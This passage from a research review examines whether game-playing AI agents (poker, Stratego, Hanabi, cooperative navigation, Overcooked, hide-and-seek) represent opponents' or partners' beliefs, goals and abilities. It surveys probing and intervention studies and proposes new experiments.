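A program's range for its own hand looks a lot like a belief that it attributes to its opponent. Suppose the program bets with the jack. It has access to its own card, but its range assigns a 3/4 probability to the king. The program therefore represents its actual card separately from what an observer would believe about it, and its search depends on the difference. If the range contained fewer kings, the opponent would call more often and the bluff would be worth less. The value of a position thus depends on what the opponent believes, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives as a reason why a value network for such games needs the ranges as input.

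The program can even work out how the opponent's beliefs depend on the opponent's hand. In equilibrium, the first player never opens with a bet when holding the queen, so a second player who holds the king and faces a bet knows that it is a bluff. A second player who holds the queen and faces a bet assigns a probability of 1/4 to a bluff.

However, these are the beliefs of a perfect reasoner who knows the program's strategy. Suppose a real opponent wrongly thinks the program never bluffs, and so folds the queen to every bet. Bluffing with the jack would then lose only 0.5 chips on average, compared with 1 for checking, so the program should bluff with every jack. But the range after a bet would still give the jack a probability of 1/4, because the program computes the range from its own strategy. It uses the same number for how it plays and for what its opponent believes about how it plays,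 so it can't represent the opponent's mistake. The range would also be the same for an opponent who hadn't noticed an earlier raise.

ReBeL doesn't need the real opponent's beliefs to match its ranges. In a match, it has no access to the opponent's strategy, and treating a computed strategy as exact can lead to large losses. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gains two points instead of one if either player chooses scissors. In equilibrium, players choose rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Suppose a program calculates that its opponent plays rock 40.01% of the time and paper 39.99%. Always playing paper is then a best response, but an opponent who expects this can win every round with scissors.

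ReBeL avoids this by running the same search as in training, stopping it at a random step, and assuming that both players follow the strategies from that step. Brown and colleagues prove that, with an accurate value network, this approximates equilibrium play on average even if the assumption about the opponent is wrong.

The range is more than a prediction of behaviour, because it represents what someone could conclude about a card without seeing it. But it describes what an ideal observer would conclude, not what the actual opponent believes. So it is reasonable to say that ReBeL represents beliefs about its own hand, but not that it has worked out what its opponent believes. The designers built this representation into the search and supplied it to the network, so ReBeL is no evidence that networks learn to represent beliefs without help.

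### Bluffs by trained agents

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked with Facebook to develop Pluribus, a program that plays six-player Texas Hold'em. It outplayed more than a dozen elite professionals, according to *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* (Science News). Carnegie Mellon describes a hand in which Pluribus "sets a trap" for professionals and wins. *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table* (Technology Networks) describes a hand that Pluribus wins with a "massive bluff".

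Pluribus computed the core of its strategy in eight days of counterfactual regret minimisation on a single 64-core server. According to Brown and Sandholm, its strategy is fixed and doesn't adapt to its opponents' observed tendencies. Its bluffs therefore can't have depended on anything it had learned about the professionals it played. Beating them is good evidence that Pluribus mixes bluffs and strong bets well, but an equilibrium strategy in Kuhn poker also mixes them well, and it is just a table of probabilities.

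DeepNash, the Stratego agent, is a more interesting case because it bluffs without any search or explicit model of its opponent. Perolat and colleagues illustrate three bluffs from games against people:

- DeepNash chased a high-ranking piece with an unrevealed Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as if the Scout were the powerful 10. The opponent attacked it with the Spy, which can capture the 10, and lost the Spy.
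- DeepNash moved its unrevealed 10 in a way that made it look weaker. The opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8.
- DeepNash brought a Scout close to the opponent's 10, as a player might do with a Spy. A few moves later, this allowed DeepNash to capture a 5.

Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "deception" because a human observer would naturally interpret the behaviour that way. They measured how often DeepNash won, and chose these games as illustrations. The games show that human opponents misjudged the pieces, but not that DeepNash represented those mistakes. In self-play, an unknown piece that chased an 8 may often have driven it away, because the chaser could have been the 10. Training would then reward such chases for the same reason that regret rewards betting the jack.

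DeepNash's value network responds to how much information DeepNash has kept hidden. In one game, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8, but none of its remaining pieces had been revealed, while the opponent had revealed most of its strongest ones. DeepNash estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won. In another position, it assigned zero probability to capturing a 6 with its 9, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. Having learned that hidden pieces are valuable could explain both examples, and an agent can learn this without representing what the opponent thinks each piece is.

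An agent doesn't seem to need an explicit model of its opponent's beliefs to achieve superhuman play in a game with a lot of bluffing. Sokota and colleagues built a version of Ataraxos for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces per player and rewards bluffing more than the full game does. It won all four of its 50-game series against three two-time world champions. Its belief network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces but doesn't predict what the opponent believes about Ataraxos's pieces.

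### Looking for the opponent's belief

No published study seems to have looked inside a bluffing agent's network for a representation of what the opponent believes about the agent's hand. The closest work looks for a representation of the opponent's cards instead, as Mohan did in rummy. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) similarly prompted language models to say which card another player was most likely to hold in a three-player version of Kuhn poker with 20 cards.

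If an agent stops bluffing when its opponent can peek at its card, that doesn't show that it models the opponent's beliefs, because peeking changes the game and therefore equilibrium play. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker sometimes peeks, and the first player can't tell when. A second player who has seen the jack will call with the queen. If the second player peeks more than a third of the time, bluffing with the jack loses more on average than checking, even if the second player always folds the queen when they haven't peeked. A program using counterfactual regret minimisation would learn from its scores to stop bluffing, without representing anyone's beliefs.

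Telling the agent about each peek during training wouldn't show whether it models its opponent's beliefs. The program would keep separate totals for hands with and without a peek, and would learn not to bluff after a peek. If peeks instead first appeared during testing, an agent that kept bluffing might do so only because it hadn't been trained on them.

A better experiment would adapt the goggles test. The agent first learns ordinary Kuhn poker. It then plays extra training hands, always second, against a scripted player whose card is in a sleeve. The agent can see the card through a red sleeve but not through a blue one. Sometimes the dealer swaps the card for the spare one, either in full view or behind a screen. The agent learns how the sleeves and the screen affect its own view, but because the scripted player ignores them, the agent never sees how they affect anyone else's play.

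In the test, the agent plays first and has the king in a red sleeve, so the opponent can see it. The dealer then swaps the king for the jack. The agent sees the swap and can infer that the opponent holds the queen.

| The opponent | What the opponent takes the agent's card to be | Agent's score for betting | Agent's score for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not see the swap | King | +1 | −1 |
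| Sees the swap | Jack | −2 | −1 |

An agent that represents what the opponent believes should bet in the first case and check in the second. An agent following a rule such as "don't bluff if the opponent has seen your card" would check in both. As in the goggles test, the agent should receive no reward for these hands.

If the agent passed this test, researchers could copy activations from the hidden-swap case into the visible-swap case and see whether the agent starts to bet. The copied activations might just encode a general willingness to bet, so the experiment should also include hands where the agent holds the king. An opponent who thinks the agent has the jack will call, which makes betting with the king more profitable. Activations that encode "the opponent thinks I have the jack" should make the agent more likely to bet with the king and less likely to bet with the jack. A general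 willingness to bet would shift the agent's betting in the same direction with both cards.

An agent might also pass by using its own policy to work out what it would do in the opponent's position. But to get the right answer, it would have to ignore the swap that it saw and the opponent didn't, so it would still need to keep track of what the opponent had seen.

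## What do Hanabi agents believe about their partners?

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own. They choose actions to help their partners draw the right conclusions.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds a stack in each colour from 1 to 5 and scores a point per card, for a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in another player's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and scores 0 if it loses all three.

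Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed Hanabi as a test of reasoning about other agents' beliefs and intentions. They calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to reveal both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards it needs. Players therefore have to convey more with a hint than its literal meaning. If someone points out your only red card when they could have given a different hint, the card is probably playable.

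Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. Suppose Ann tells Cara that one of her cards is a 2. The white 2 is playable, so Cara will assume that she holds it. In fact she holds the red 2, which would fail because nobody has played the red 1. Ben, who plays before Cara, can see her card and realizes that the hint would mislead her. He concludes that he must hold the red 1, probably as his newest card, and plays it, which makes Cara's red 2 playable. To do this, Ben has to predict Cara's false belief and work out what Ann intended.

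### How a code forms

Agents trained by self-play can develop codes without such reasoning. Suppose exactly one of a player's first two cards is playable, and everyone already knows that the player's other cards include a red one and a yellow one. The player then learns nothing new from the literal meaning of a "red" or "yellow" hint. Early in training, the hinting agent happens to say "red" 60% of the time when the second card is playable and 40% of the time when the first one is. After "red", the second card is playable with probability 0.6, so training makes the receiving agent more likely to play it. This makes "red" the better hint when the second card is playable, so the hinting agent learns to say it more often in that case.

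The two changes reinforce each other until "red" always means "play your second card". If chance favoured the first card early in another training run, "red" would come to mean "play your first card" instead. Agents from the two runs would then misread each other's "red" hints every time.

Bard and colleagues found codes like this. One of their agents used colour hints to tell its partner that it could probably discard its fourth card, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play. Their ten best two-player agents of this kind each scored at least 20 with a copy of itself, but some scored almost nothing with any of the others. In *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022) tested 13 agents trained with SAD, a self-play method that gives agents extra information during training. These agents averaged 23.97 with themselves and 6.26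 with agents from other training runs (cross-play).

Good cross-play does not by itself show that an agent models its partner. Bard and colleagues trained agents that remembered only the last action, and these settled on nearly the same strategy in every run.

### A belief that everyone shares

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019) introduced the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Like ReBeL in poker, BAD tracks an explicit public belief about every player's hidden cards, based only on public information.

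Before each turn, a shared policy network produces a plan that assigns an action to everything the acting player might see. All the players know the plan. Once they see the action, they update the public belief by Bayes' rule:

P(cards | action) ∝ P(cards) if the plan assigns that action to those cards, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the plan tells Alice to hint "red" if Bob's newest card is playable and to discard otherwise. The public belief gives Bob's newest card a 25% chance of being playable. If Alice says "red", the chance rises to 100%, and if she discards, it falls to 0. (In this example, everyone already knows that Bob has a red card, so the hint is legal either way.)

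BAD learned a code of this kind. After an agent hinted "red" or "yellow", its partner played its newest card more than 80% of the time. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the agents' information about the cards came from conventions, and the rest from literal hints and card counting. In the two-player game, BAD scored 24.17 when lost games earned points for the cards played, and 23.92 when they counted as 0. Recurrent networks without the Bayesian update scored 23.92 under the first scoring rule, so an explicit public belief helped but was not necessary for strong play. Ataraxos, the Stratego agent, now holds the best Hanabi scores.

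The public belief avoids an endless series of beliefs about beliefs because every player computes the same probabilities. Like ReBeL's ranges, it comes close to representing what another player believes. Bob's belief differs from it only because he can also see Alice's cards.

However, this works only if Bob knows the plan. If he reads "red" differently, BAD's public belief will still represent him as knowing that his newest card is playable. SmartBot, a hand-written program that Bard and colleagues describe, can make the reverse mistake of misreading its partner's actions, because it interprets every action as though its partner were also SmartBot. With a different partner, it may conclude that one of its cards cannot be any card in the deck. When Bard and colleagues paired it with learned agents, it crashed every time, because those agents made moves that it assumes nobody would make.

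### Reading the partner as if it had acted at random

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, remove arbitrary codes by changing how agents interpret the past. An off-belief learning (OBL) agent assumes that all earlier actions came from a fixed base policy, but that everyone will follow the new policy from now on. At level 1, the base policy chooses actions at random. A random player's choices reveal nothing about the hidden cards, so the agent's belief depends only on what it has observed:

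B(x | h) = P(x) × Π P(oₜ | x) / Σ P(x′) × Π P(oₜ | x′).

Here h is the agent's history, x is one possible course of the game, including the hidden cards, and oₜ is what the agent observed at turn t. The sum covers every possible course x′. An ordinary belief would also multiply by the probability that the partner would have chosen its actions given x, but OBL leaves that factor out.

For example, suppose your partner points out your only red card. The red stack has reached 1, and you can see no other red cards, so nine remain: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only the 2s are playable, so if you take the hint literally, the chance that your card is playable is 2/9, or 22%. If your partner would give this hint 90% of the time for a playable card and 10% of the time for an unplayable one, the chance rises to 72%. A level-1 agent uses 22% for every partner.

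Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet, hidden from Bob, is a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light, give up 5 points to show Bob the pet, or end the game for 1 point. If the game continues, Bob either guesses, winning 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or stops for half a point. Self-play agents learn to use the light as a code, so pairs from different runs score +10 or −10 depending on whether their codes match. OBL agents treat the light as uninformative about the pet. They learn to show Bob the pet in every training run, which earns 10 − 5 = 5 points.

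From level 2 up, each level uses the agent from the level below as its base policy. A level-2 agent can therefore infer that a partner who passes up an apparently good move probably knows something against it. Hu and colleagues prove that each base policy leads to a single new policy, provided players take turns and a setting for randomness stays fixed. In practice, separate training runs produce nearly the same policy. The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. Other-Play trains agents to treat the colours as interchangeable.

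| Method | With itself | With other training runs | With a bot trained on human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| OBL, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| OBL, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| OBL, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

(The cross-play figure for SAD is lower than the one Muglich and colleagues report, although both groups used agents from the same release.)

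Level 1 scores almost 21 points without inferring anything from its partner's choices, so a good Hanabi score is weak evidence that an agent models its partner. Level 1's model of its partner is deliberately wrong, but it still does far better than SAD with the human-like bot, because assuming that a hint carries no hidden message does less damage than confidently inferring the wrong message.

### Learning from many partners

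Muglich and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to interpret the actions of unfamiliar partners. An agent needs its partner's policy to update its belief by Bayes' rule, but a new partner's policy isn't available. They therefore trained a transformer on games by several agents to predict a player's hidden cards directly from that player's observations. On games played by partners that weren't in its training data, the transformer was nearly as accurate as a model trained on those partners.

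They then trained a playing agent with six SAD partners and tested it with the other seven. It averaged 12.36 points when it also received the belief model's hidden state and 10.29 when it didn't. With agents trained by Other-Play, the same addition raised the score from 17.49 to 18.30, though the evidence for this smaller gain is weaker.

The belief model may infer its partner's code from earlier moves, or it may have learned meanings that many codes share. Researchers could test this by comparing games that end with the same hint and the same visible cards, but in which the partner's earlier moves reveal different codes. The model should predict different hands in these games only if it identifies the code.

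Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, achieved good cross-play without any special treatment of beliefs. Their agent, R3D2, learns by ordinary self-play but reads the game as text through a small language model. It can play with two to five players, and in the two-player game it scores about as well with R3D2 agents from other training runs as with itself. The researchers suggest that text helps because positions that differ only in the names of the colours look almost the same when written out. If so, agents from different runs cooperate well because they learn similar conventions, not because they work out what a partner means. The language model had also been trained on human text, so R3D2 provides weaker evidence about what agents learn from play alone.

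### Building in the partner's belief

*Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues, 2019) describes the most direct attempt to represent what a partner believes. The agent first calculates probabilities for its own cards from the hints and the visible cards, then estimates what its partner would calculate about the partner's own cards.

This second step is hard because the partner sees cards that the agent can't. If Alice holds the red 5, Bob knows that he doesn't, but Alice doesn't know that Bob knows this. The agent therefore assumes that the partner sees the agent's most likely hand. It also puts the partner's real cards back among the unknown ones.

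The agent received both sets of probabilities as input and earned an extra reward for hints that moved the partner's estimated belief closer to the partner's real cards. The average self-play scores were as follows.

| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added beliefs | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| Belief about its own cards | 21.55 | 19.78 | 17.40 | 18.87 |
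| Own cards and partner's belief | 21.43 | 19.76 | 19.13 | 18.49 |

Adding the partner's belief clearly raised the score only in four-player games. Fuchs and colleagues report that without the extra reward, the nested beliefs did not improve on the original agent. An agent may therefore gain little from an estimate of its partner's belief, much as the gin rummy agents gained nothing from seeing the opponent's hand.

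The estimate keeps the partner's belief separate from the truth, which the agent knows because it can see the partner's cards. But the estimate includes only literal hints and card counts. If Bob takes "red" to mean "play your second card", the agent cannot represent what he concludes.

### Measuring what hints convey

A drop in cross-play shows that agents relied on a convention, but not which one. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a more direct measure. For each card played, they calculate the exact probability that the play fails, given only the literal hints and visible cards. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. In the earlier example with the red card, the literal probability of failure is 78%. If players made 100 such plays and only 10 failed, the gap would be 68 percentage points.

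| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 points |
| OBL, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 points |
| OBL, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 points |
| OBL, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 points |

Fukushima and colleagues prove that, over many games, the gap is zero if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only information revealed in the game so far, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. A lasting gap therefore shows that at least one condition fails, but not that the player understood the partner's intention. For example, a simple program that always plays the card its partner points out can have a gap of 15.5 points if the partner points out playable cards.

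The same study suggests that people's plays fail more often when they misread their partner's hints. In earlier experiments, people played with three hand-written programs. Full and Intentional choose hints to get the person to take particular actions, while Outer just gives informative hints. Judged by the literal information in the hints, people took similar risks with all three, about 38–41% per play, but their plays failed 14.4% of the time with Full and 34.4% with Outer. One explanation is that people kept treating Outer's hints as requests to play a card.

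*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) breaks the gap down by situation. About three quarters of the level-5 agents' gap comes from cards that they play immediately after a colour hint. If the hints are taken literally, 41.1% of these plays should fail, but only 0.8% do. The higher levels seem to gain mostly from a single rule, that a colour hint marks a card as playable. This looks much more like a shared habit than increasingly deep reasoning about a partner, even though each level interprets the one below it.

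Stopping level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint lowered their average score from 24.10 to 22.07. Many of the blocked plays happened a turn later instead. Forbidding the agents to play any card that they knew only by its colour lowered the score by 5.77 points. The convention therefore depends on what the agent knows about the card, not just on how recently the hint came.

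People did far better than the OBL agents when a hint about one card leads the partner to play another, as in the two-player version of the finesse. When people played a card that no hint had touched, right after a colour hint about a different card, the chance of failure based on literal information alone was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed. No OBL level learned to do this, and the level-5 agents rarely tried. But the people came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so many had probably learned the finesse as a rule and didn't need to work out their partner's thinking.

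Knowing a partner's conventions in advance can help an agent cooperate. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave language models a written description of basic human conventions and had them write Hanabi policies as computer code. When paired with a bot that follows these conventions, the policies scored higher than earlier methods for cooperating with unfamiliar partners. The earlier methods don't use conventions agreed in advance, so this result doesn't fairly compare how well the methods understand a partner. The written policies also did worse than the strongest earlier methods in self-play and in cross-play between training runs. Agents trained in self-play with such a policy as a guide roughly matched the strongest methods on both measures and scored highest with the bot.

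### Do they represent what the partner believes?

The beliefs in these systems are mostly about the agent's own cards. The agent infers its cards partly from its partner's actions, and what it infers depends on its model of the partner's policy. BAD assumes that the partner knows its plan, OBL assumes a fixed base policy, and the belief model of Muglich and colleagues learns from many policies. Only BAD's public belief and the nested beliefs of Fuchs and colleagues come close to representing what the partner believes, and their designers built both in. None of these researchers tested whether a network trained only on the score develops such a representation.

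Such a test would be possible with partners who use different codes. Suppose an agent trains with some partners who use "red" to mean "play your second card" and others who use it to mean "play your first card", and it can tell which code a partner uses from that partner's earlier hints. If the agent then responds correctly to "red" from new partners of both kinds, it has identified the code. The code is an agent type, and the agent could use it without representing any of the partner's beliefs.

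A three-player game could test whether an agent represents a partner's mistaken belief. Suppose the agent watches a hinter who uses the "second card" code say "red" to a partner who uses the "first card" code. The partner now wrongly believes its first card is playable and is about to lose a life by playing it. An agent that represents this mistake should step in, perhaps by hinting that the first card is a 5. An agent with a single public belief based on the hinter's code would expect the partner to play its second card, so it would have no reason to step in.

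An agent might still step in because it has learned a rule that this partner plays its first card after "red". To test this, the partner in some games should already know from an earlier hint that its first card is a 5, when no stack has reached 4. A partner that keeps track of its own cards would not play the 5, whatever "red" usually means. An agent that follows the rule would waste a hint trying to stop the play, while one that tracks the partner's beliefs would save the token.

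## When do agents come to represent a partner's or rival's goals and abilities?

Hanabi agents mostly have to work out what a hint means. Agents that move in a shared space often benefit more from knowing where another agent is heading or what it is good at. Several researchers have looked for this information in networks trained only to do a task, and others have trained separate modules to supply it.

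### Predicting where partners will end up

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, studied three agents that have to cover three landmarks on a flat surface. The reward is higher when every landmark has an agent nearby and lower when agents collide. The agents can't send messages, so each has to pick a landmark that the others will leave free.

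At each of 25 steps, an agent's policy network receives 14 numbers: its own velocity and position, and the positions of the landmarks and the other two agents relative to itself. The network has two hidden layers and no memory. After training the agents, the researchers recorded 4,000 episodes and trained linear probes to predict which landmark another agent would occupy at the end of the episode.

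Probes on the first hidden layer were right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They did better than probes on the network's input or on the second layer, and probes on the agent's actions did little better than chance. The journal version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), reports accuracy of 55–80% for the first layer and close to chance for the input. Accuracy rose during the episode but was above chance even at the first step.

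### Favourite landmarks

Under the standard training method, each agent came to favour one landmark. In one training run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three. A probe can predict such an agent's choice almost perfectly by always giving the same answer, which made the first probe results look much too good. The researchers therefore trained new agents and changed the agents' order in every episode, so that no agent could rely on a particular partner going to the same landmark every time. The accuracies above come from these new agents.

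Having favourite landmarks also made the original agents poor partners. Matiisen and colleagues paired each agent with two scripted agents that went straight to fixed landmarks, leaving the third landmark free. When the original agents in this run played together, they covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes.

| Agent | Favourite landmark | Success when only the favourite was free | Success when only the least favourite was free |
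|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Landmark 1 (74% of successful episodes) | 65% | 3% |
| 2 | Landmark 2 (75%) | 75% | 2% |
| 3 | Landmark 3 (99%) | 78% | 2% |

An agent that looked for the free landmark would have done well in both columns. The journal version compares several ways to train such an agent, with results averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Success with partners from the same run | Success with fixed-goal partners |
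|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2% | 31.0% |
| Several versions of each agent | 60.8% | 29.5% |
| One network shared by all three agents | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Order of agents changed every episode | 43.0% | 40.4% |

Training several versions of each agent gave the agents more varied partners, but they still developed favourites. The extra variety probably never made an agent's favourite the wrong choice. Changing the order did help with unfamiliar partners, although these agents seemed to do worse than the standard ones with partners from their own training run.

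### An intention or a likely destination?

The journal version defines an intention as a plan to cover a specific landmark, but the probes learned to predict where an agent ended up. The network receives only one snapshot at a time, without the other agents' velocities. If a partner is at the same point in two episodes, heading for the left landmark in one and the right landmark in the other, and everything else is equal, the network receives the same 14 numbers both times, so its activations are identical. At most, they can encode where agents in that position usually end up. This is behaviour prediction, although it may be all the agent needs.

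Much of the answer may be simple geometry. The journal version suggests that the probes beat chance at the first step because agents often go to the nearest landmark. A linear probe on the input can't apply this rule. If a landmark is at l and another agent is at q, the squared distance between them is

|l|² − 2 l·q + |q|²,

which contains products of the inputs, and a weighted sum can't multiply its inputs together. A hidden layer can approximate these products. The improvement from the input to the first layer might therefore mean only that the network has computed some distances. To check, researchers could compare the probes with a rule that always predicts the nearest landmark, and with probes on an untrained network.

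An agent's own destination is also a clue to where its partners are going. If the three agents always ended up at different landmarks, knowing where one was going would raise the accuracy of guessing each of the others' destinations from 33% to 50%. They often didn't, so the real gain would be smaller, and it can't explain accuracies of 70% or more. But it fits the researchers' view that the probes never reached 100% because an agent needs to know whether its landmark will be free, not which partner is going to which of the other landmarks.

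### A goal that the partner keeps private

A recurrent network can use observations of a partner from several steps, so it could distinguish two partners that pass through the same point with different goals. The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a small experiment of this kind. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9 × 7 grid and must reach separate goals through three corridors. Each receives its own goal but not its partner's, and both lose points if they collide in a corridor.

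A linear probe on one agent's hidden state predicted the partner's corridor with an F1 score of 0.344 at the start, no better than chance, and 0.903 by the fifth step. (F1 combines how often the probe's answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) But on such a small grid, a partner's position after five steps may already reveal its corridor, and the post reports no probe on the raw input for comparison. The agents also shared one set of weights, which the post calls a "massive confound", because an agent may be predicting its partner's behavior from what it would do itself.

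The experimenter then added the probe's direction for a chosen corridor to the agent's hidden state. This barely changed the agent's next action and did not change its route. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random direction (1.35 times as large).

The post's explanation is that the policy reads the partner's goal from directions other than the one the probe found. Alternatively, the agent may avoid collisions by reacting to its partner's position, without ever using the goal. Activation patching could help distinguish these explanations because it doesn't depend on the probe having found the right direction. It would require two episodes with the partner in the same position but heading for different corridors.

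### Learning how fast a partner is

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, asked whether agents learn what their partners are good at. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and score for each soup they deliver. The two tasks are putting ingredients into the pot and serving the soup.

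Partners differed in how many steps they had to wait between actions. In training, this delay was 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps, chosen separately for each task. Testing used mostly different delays (0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 steps). The agent could see its partner but not the delays, and its own delay was always 2 steps.

The agent could also choose which task its partner worked on, so the delays mattered. Suppose, for simplicity, that each soup needs one round of each task and the agent takes 2 steps for either. Its partner takes 1 step to add the ingredients and 9 to serve. If the partner adds the ingredients while the agent serves, they can finish a soup every 2 steps. If they swap tasks, they finish one every 9 steps. If the partner is fast at serving instead, it is better for the partner to serve while the agent adds the ingredients.

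The researchers trained recurrent networks under three conditions and then used linear probes to read the partner's speed from their hidden states. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Accuracy then rose in all three conditions, but by different amounts:

- It was highest for agents that had trained with varied partners and could direct them.
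- It was lower for agents that had trained with only one partner.
- It was lowest for agents that had trained with varied partners but could not direct them.

This is what one would expect if training favours encoding only facts about a partner that affect the agent's best action. However, the probes could also partly read a new partner's speed from the hidden states of agents trained with a single partner, which never had a reason to tell partners apart. A faster partner changes what the agent sees, such as how quickly the pot fills, and the agent's memory can carry traces of this even if the agent does not use them. Some of what the probes read in the best agents is probably the same kind of trace, so the differences between the conditions are more informative than any single accuracy.

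Differences in what the agents could observe may also explain part of the gap. An agent that directs its partner can test its partner on both tasks early on. In the condition without this power, the agent had no direct evidence of its partner's speed at the second task until the partner changed tasks halfway through.

Mon-Williams and colleagues trained and tested the probes on the same 46 partners, using new episodes for the tests. The results therefore don't establish that the hidden state encodes an unfamiliar partner's speed in the same way.

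The agents' behaviour did carry over to new partners. Agents trained with varied partners delivered more soups than those trained with a single partner, and tended to give each partner the task it was faster at. The researchers also trained an agent with partners whose speeds sometimes changed during an episode, then tested it in 600-step episodes in which a partner who was fast with ingredients became fast at serving at step 300. Soup production recovered after the change, and the agent moved its partner mostly to serving. Its hidden states also came to resemble those from episodes in which the partner had been fast at serving throughout. The agent therefore updates its estimate of its partner's abilities during an episode.

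The researchers also trained "blind" agents, which receive information only about their own square and what they are holding. Here, partners only prepared ingredients, and they differed in how often they acted at random. Blind agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 for blind agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. The last figure is weak evidence about partners, because a blind agent needs memory just to keep track of what it has already done. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is better evidence that training with varied partners helps, but a blind agent could achieve this with a crude signal, such as the time since the last soup was ready.

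A partner's speed is an ability, so it is part of the partner's type, not a goal or a belief. In the main experiments, the agent chose the partner's immediate goal, so that goal was not hidden.

The researchers did not alter the speed encoding to see whether the agent uses it. They suggest starting an episode with the hidden state from an earlier one with the same partner, to see whether the agent adapts faster. Using a hidden state from an episode with the opposite kind of partner would be more revealing, because an agent that relies on its memory of the partner should then start by assigning the wrong task. To show that the speed encoding is responsible, the researchers would have to transfer only that part of the hidden state.

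The pressure to represent a partner's speed was also quite sensitive to the agent's own delay. When this delay was shorter than 2, the agent tended to learn a policy that ignored the partner's abilities, presumably because it could do most of the work alone. When the delay was longer, the agent struggled to learn an effective policy at all.

### Removing what a chaser shares with its target

Zhang, Phi and colleagues altered the activations of artificial agents in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (*Nature*, 2025), which compares pairs of these agents with pairs of interacting mice. In the agents' game, an explorer scores by visiting new tiles, and a chaser tries to block it by colliding with it. Each agent has its own recurrent network and sees only part of the arena.

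The researchers looked for activity that the two networks share. They found the pair of weighted sums of activations, one from each network, that vary together most strongly, then repeated the search for more pairs. They call each pair a shared dimension. Trained chasers and explorers had many shared dimensions, but agents trained without rewards for colliding had almost none, even when they could see each other.

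Classifiers could also read from an agent's activations whether the other agent was approaching or escaping. Chasers encoded their partner's behaviour more strongly than explorers did, and chasers with a stronger encoding achieved more collisions. Similarly, aggressive mice that tended to chase others had a stronger representation of the other mouse's behaviour.

To test whether the chaser uses its shared dimensions, the researchers removed the ten strongest from its activations before it chose each action. The chaser then collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed farther away on average. Removing a similar amount of randomly chosen activity had no significant effect. This is much stronger evidence than a probe result, because the random control rules out the possibility that any damage of this size would impair the chase.

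But the experiment doesn't show that the chaser represents a goal. The shared dimensions contain information about both agents' behaviour, and probably also about their relative positions. Losing track of the explorer's position would make the chaser fail just as surely as losing track of the explorer's goal. The explorer's goal was also the same in every game, so the chaser had no differences in goals to encode.

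### Hide-and-seek

Some of the best-known agents that seem to anticipate their opponents come from OpenAI. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) used self-play to train teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders score 1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers score the opposite. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of each episode, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

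The agents developed six strategies in turn:

1. Seekers chase, and hiders run away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place.
3. About 75 million episodes later, seekers use ramps to get over the walls.
4. After another 10 million, hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them.
5. After 380 million episodes in total, seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter.
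6. Hiders lock all the boxes before they build.

Hiders that lock a ramp before the seekers can move are not necessarily reasoning about what the seekers plan to do, although it looks that way. By that stage of training, the seekers had learned to use any available ramp, so hiders that locked the ramps scored more. Training would reinforce this habit whether or not the network represented the seekers' plans. A poker program can similarly learn to bluff from its scores alone.

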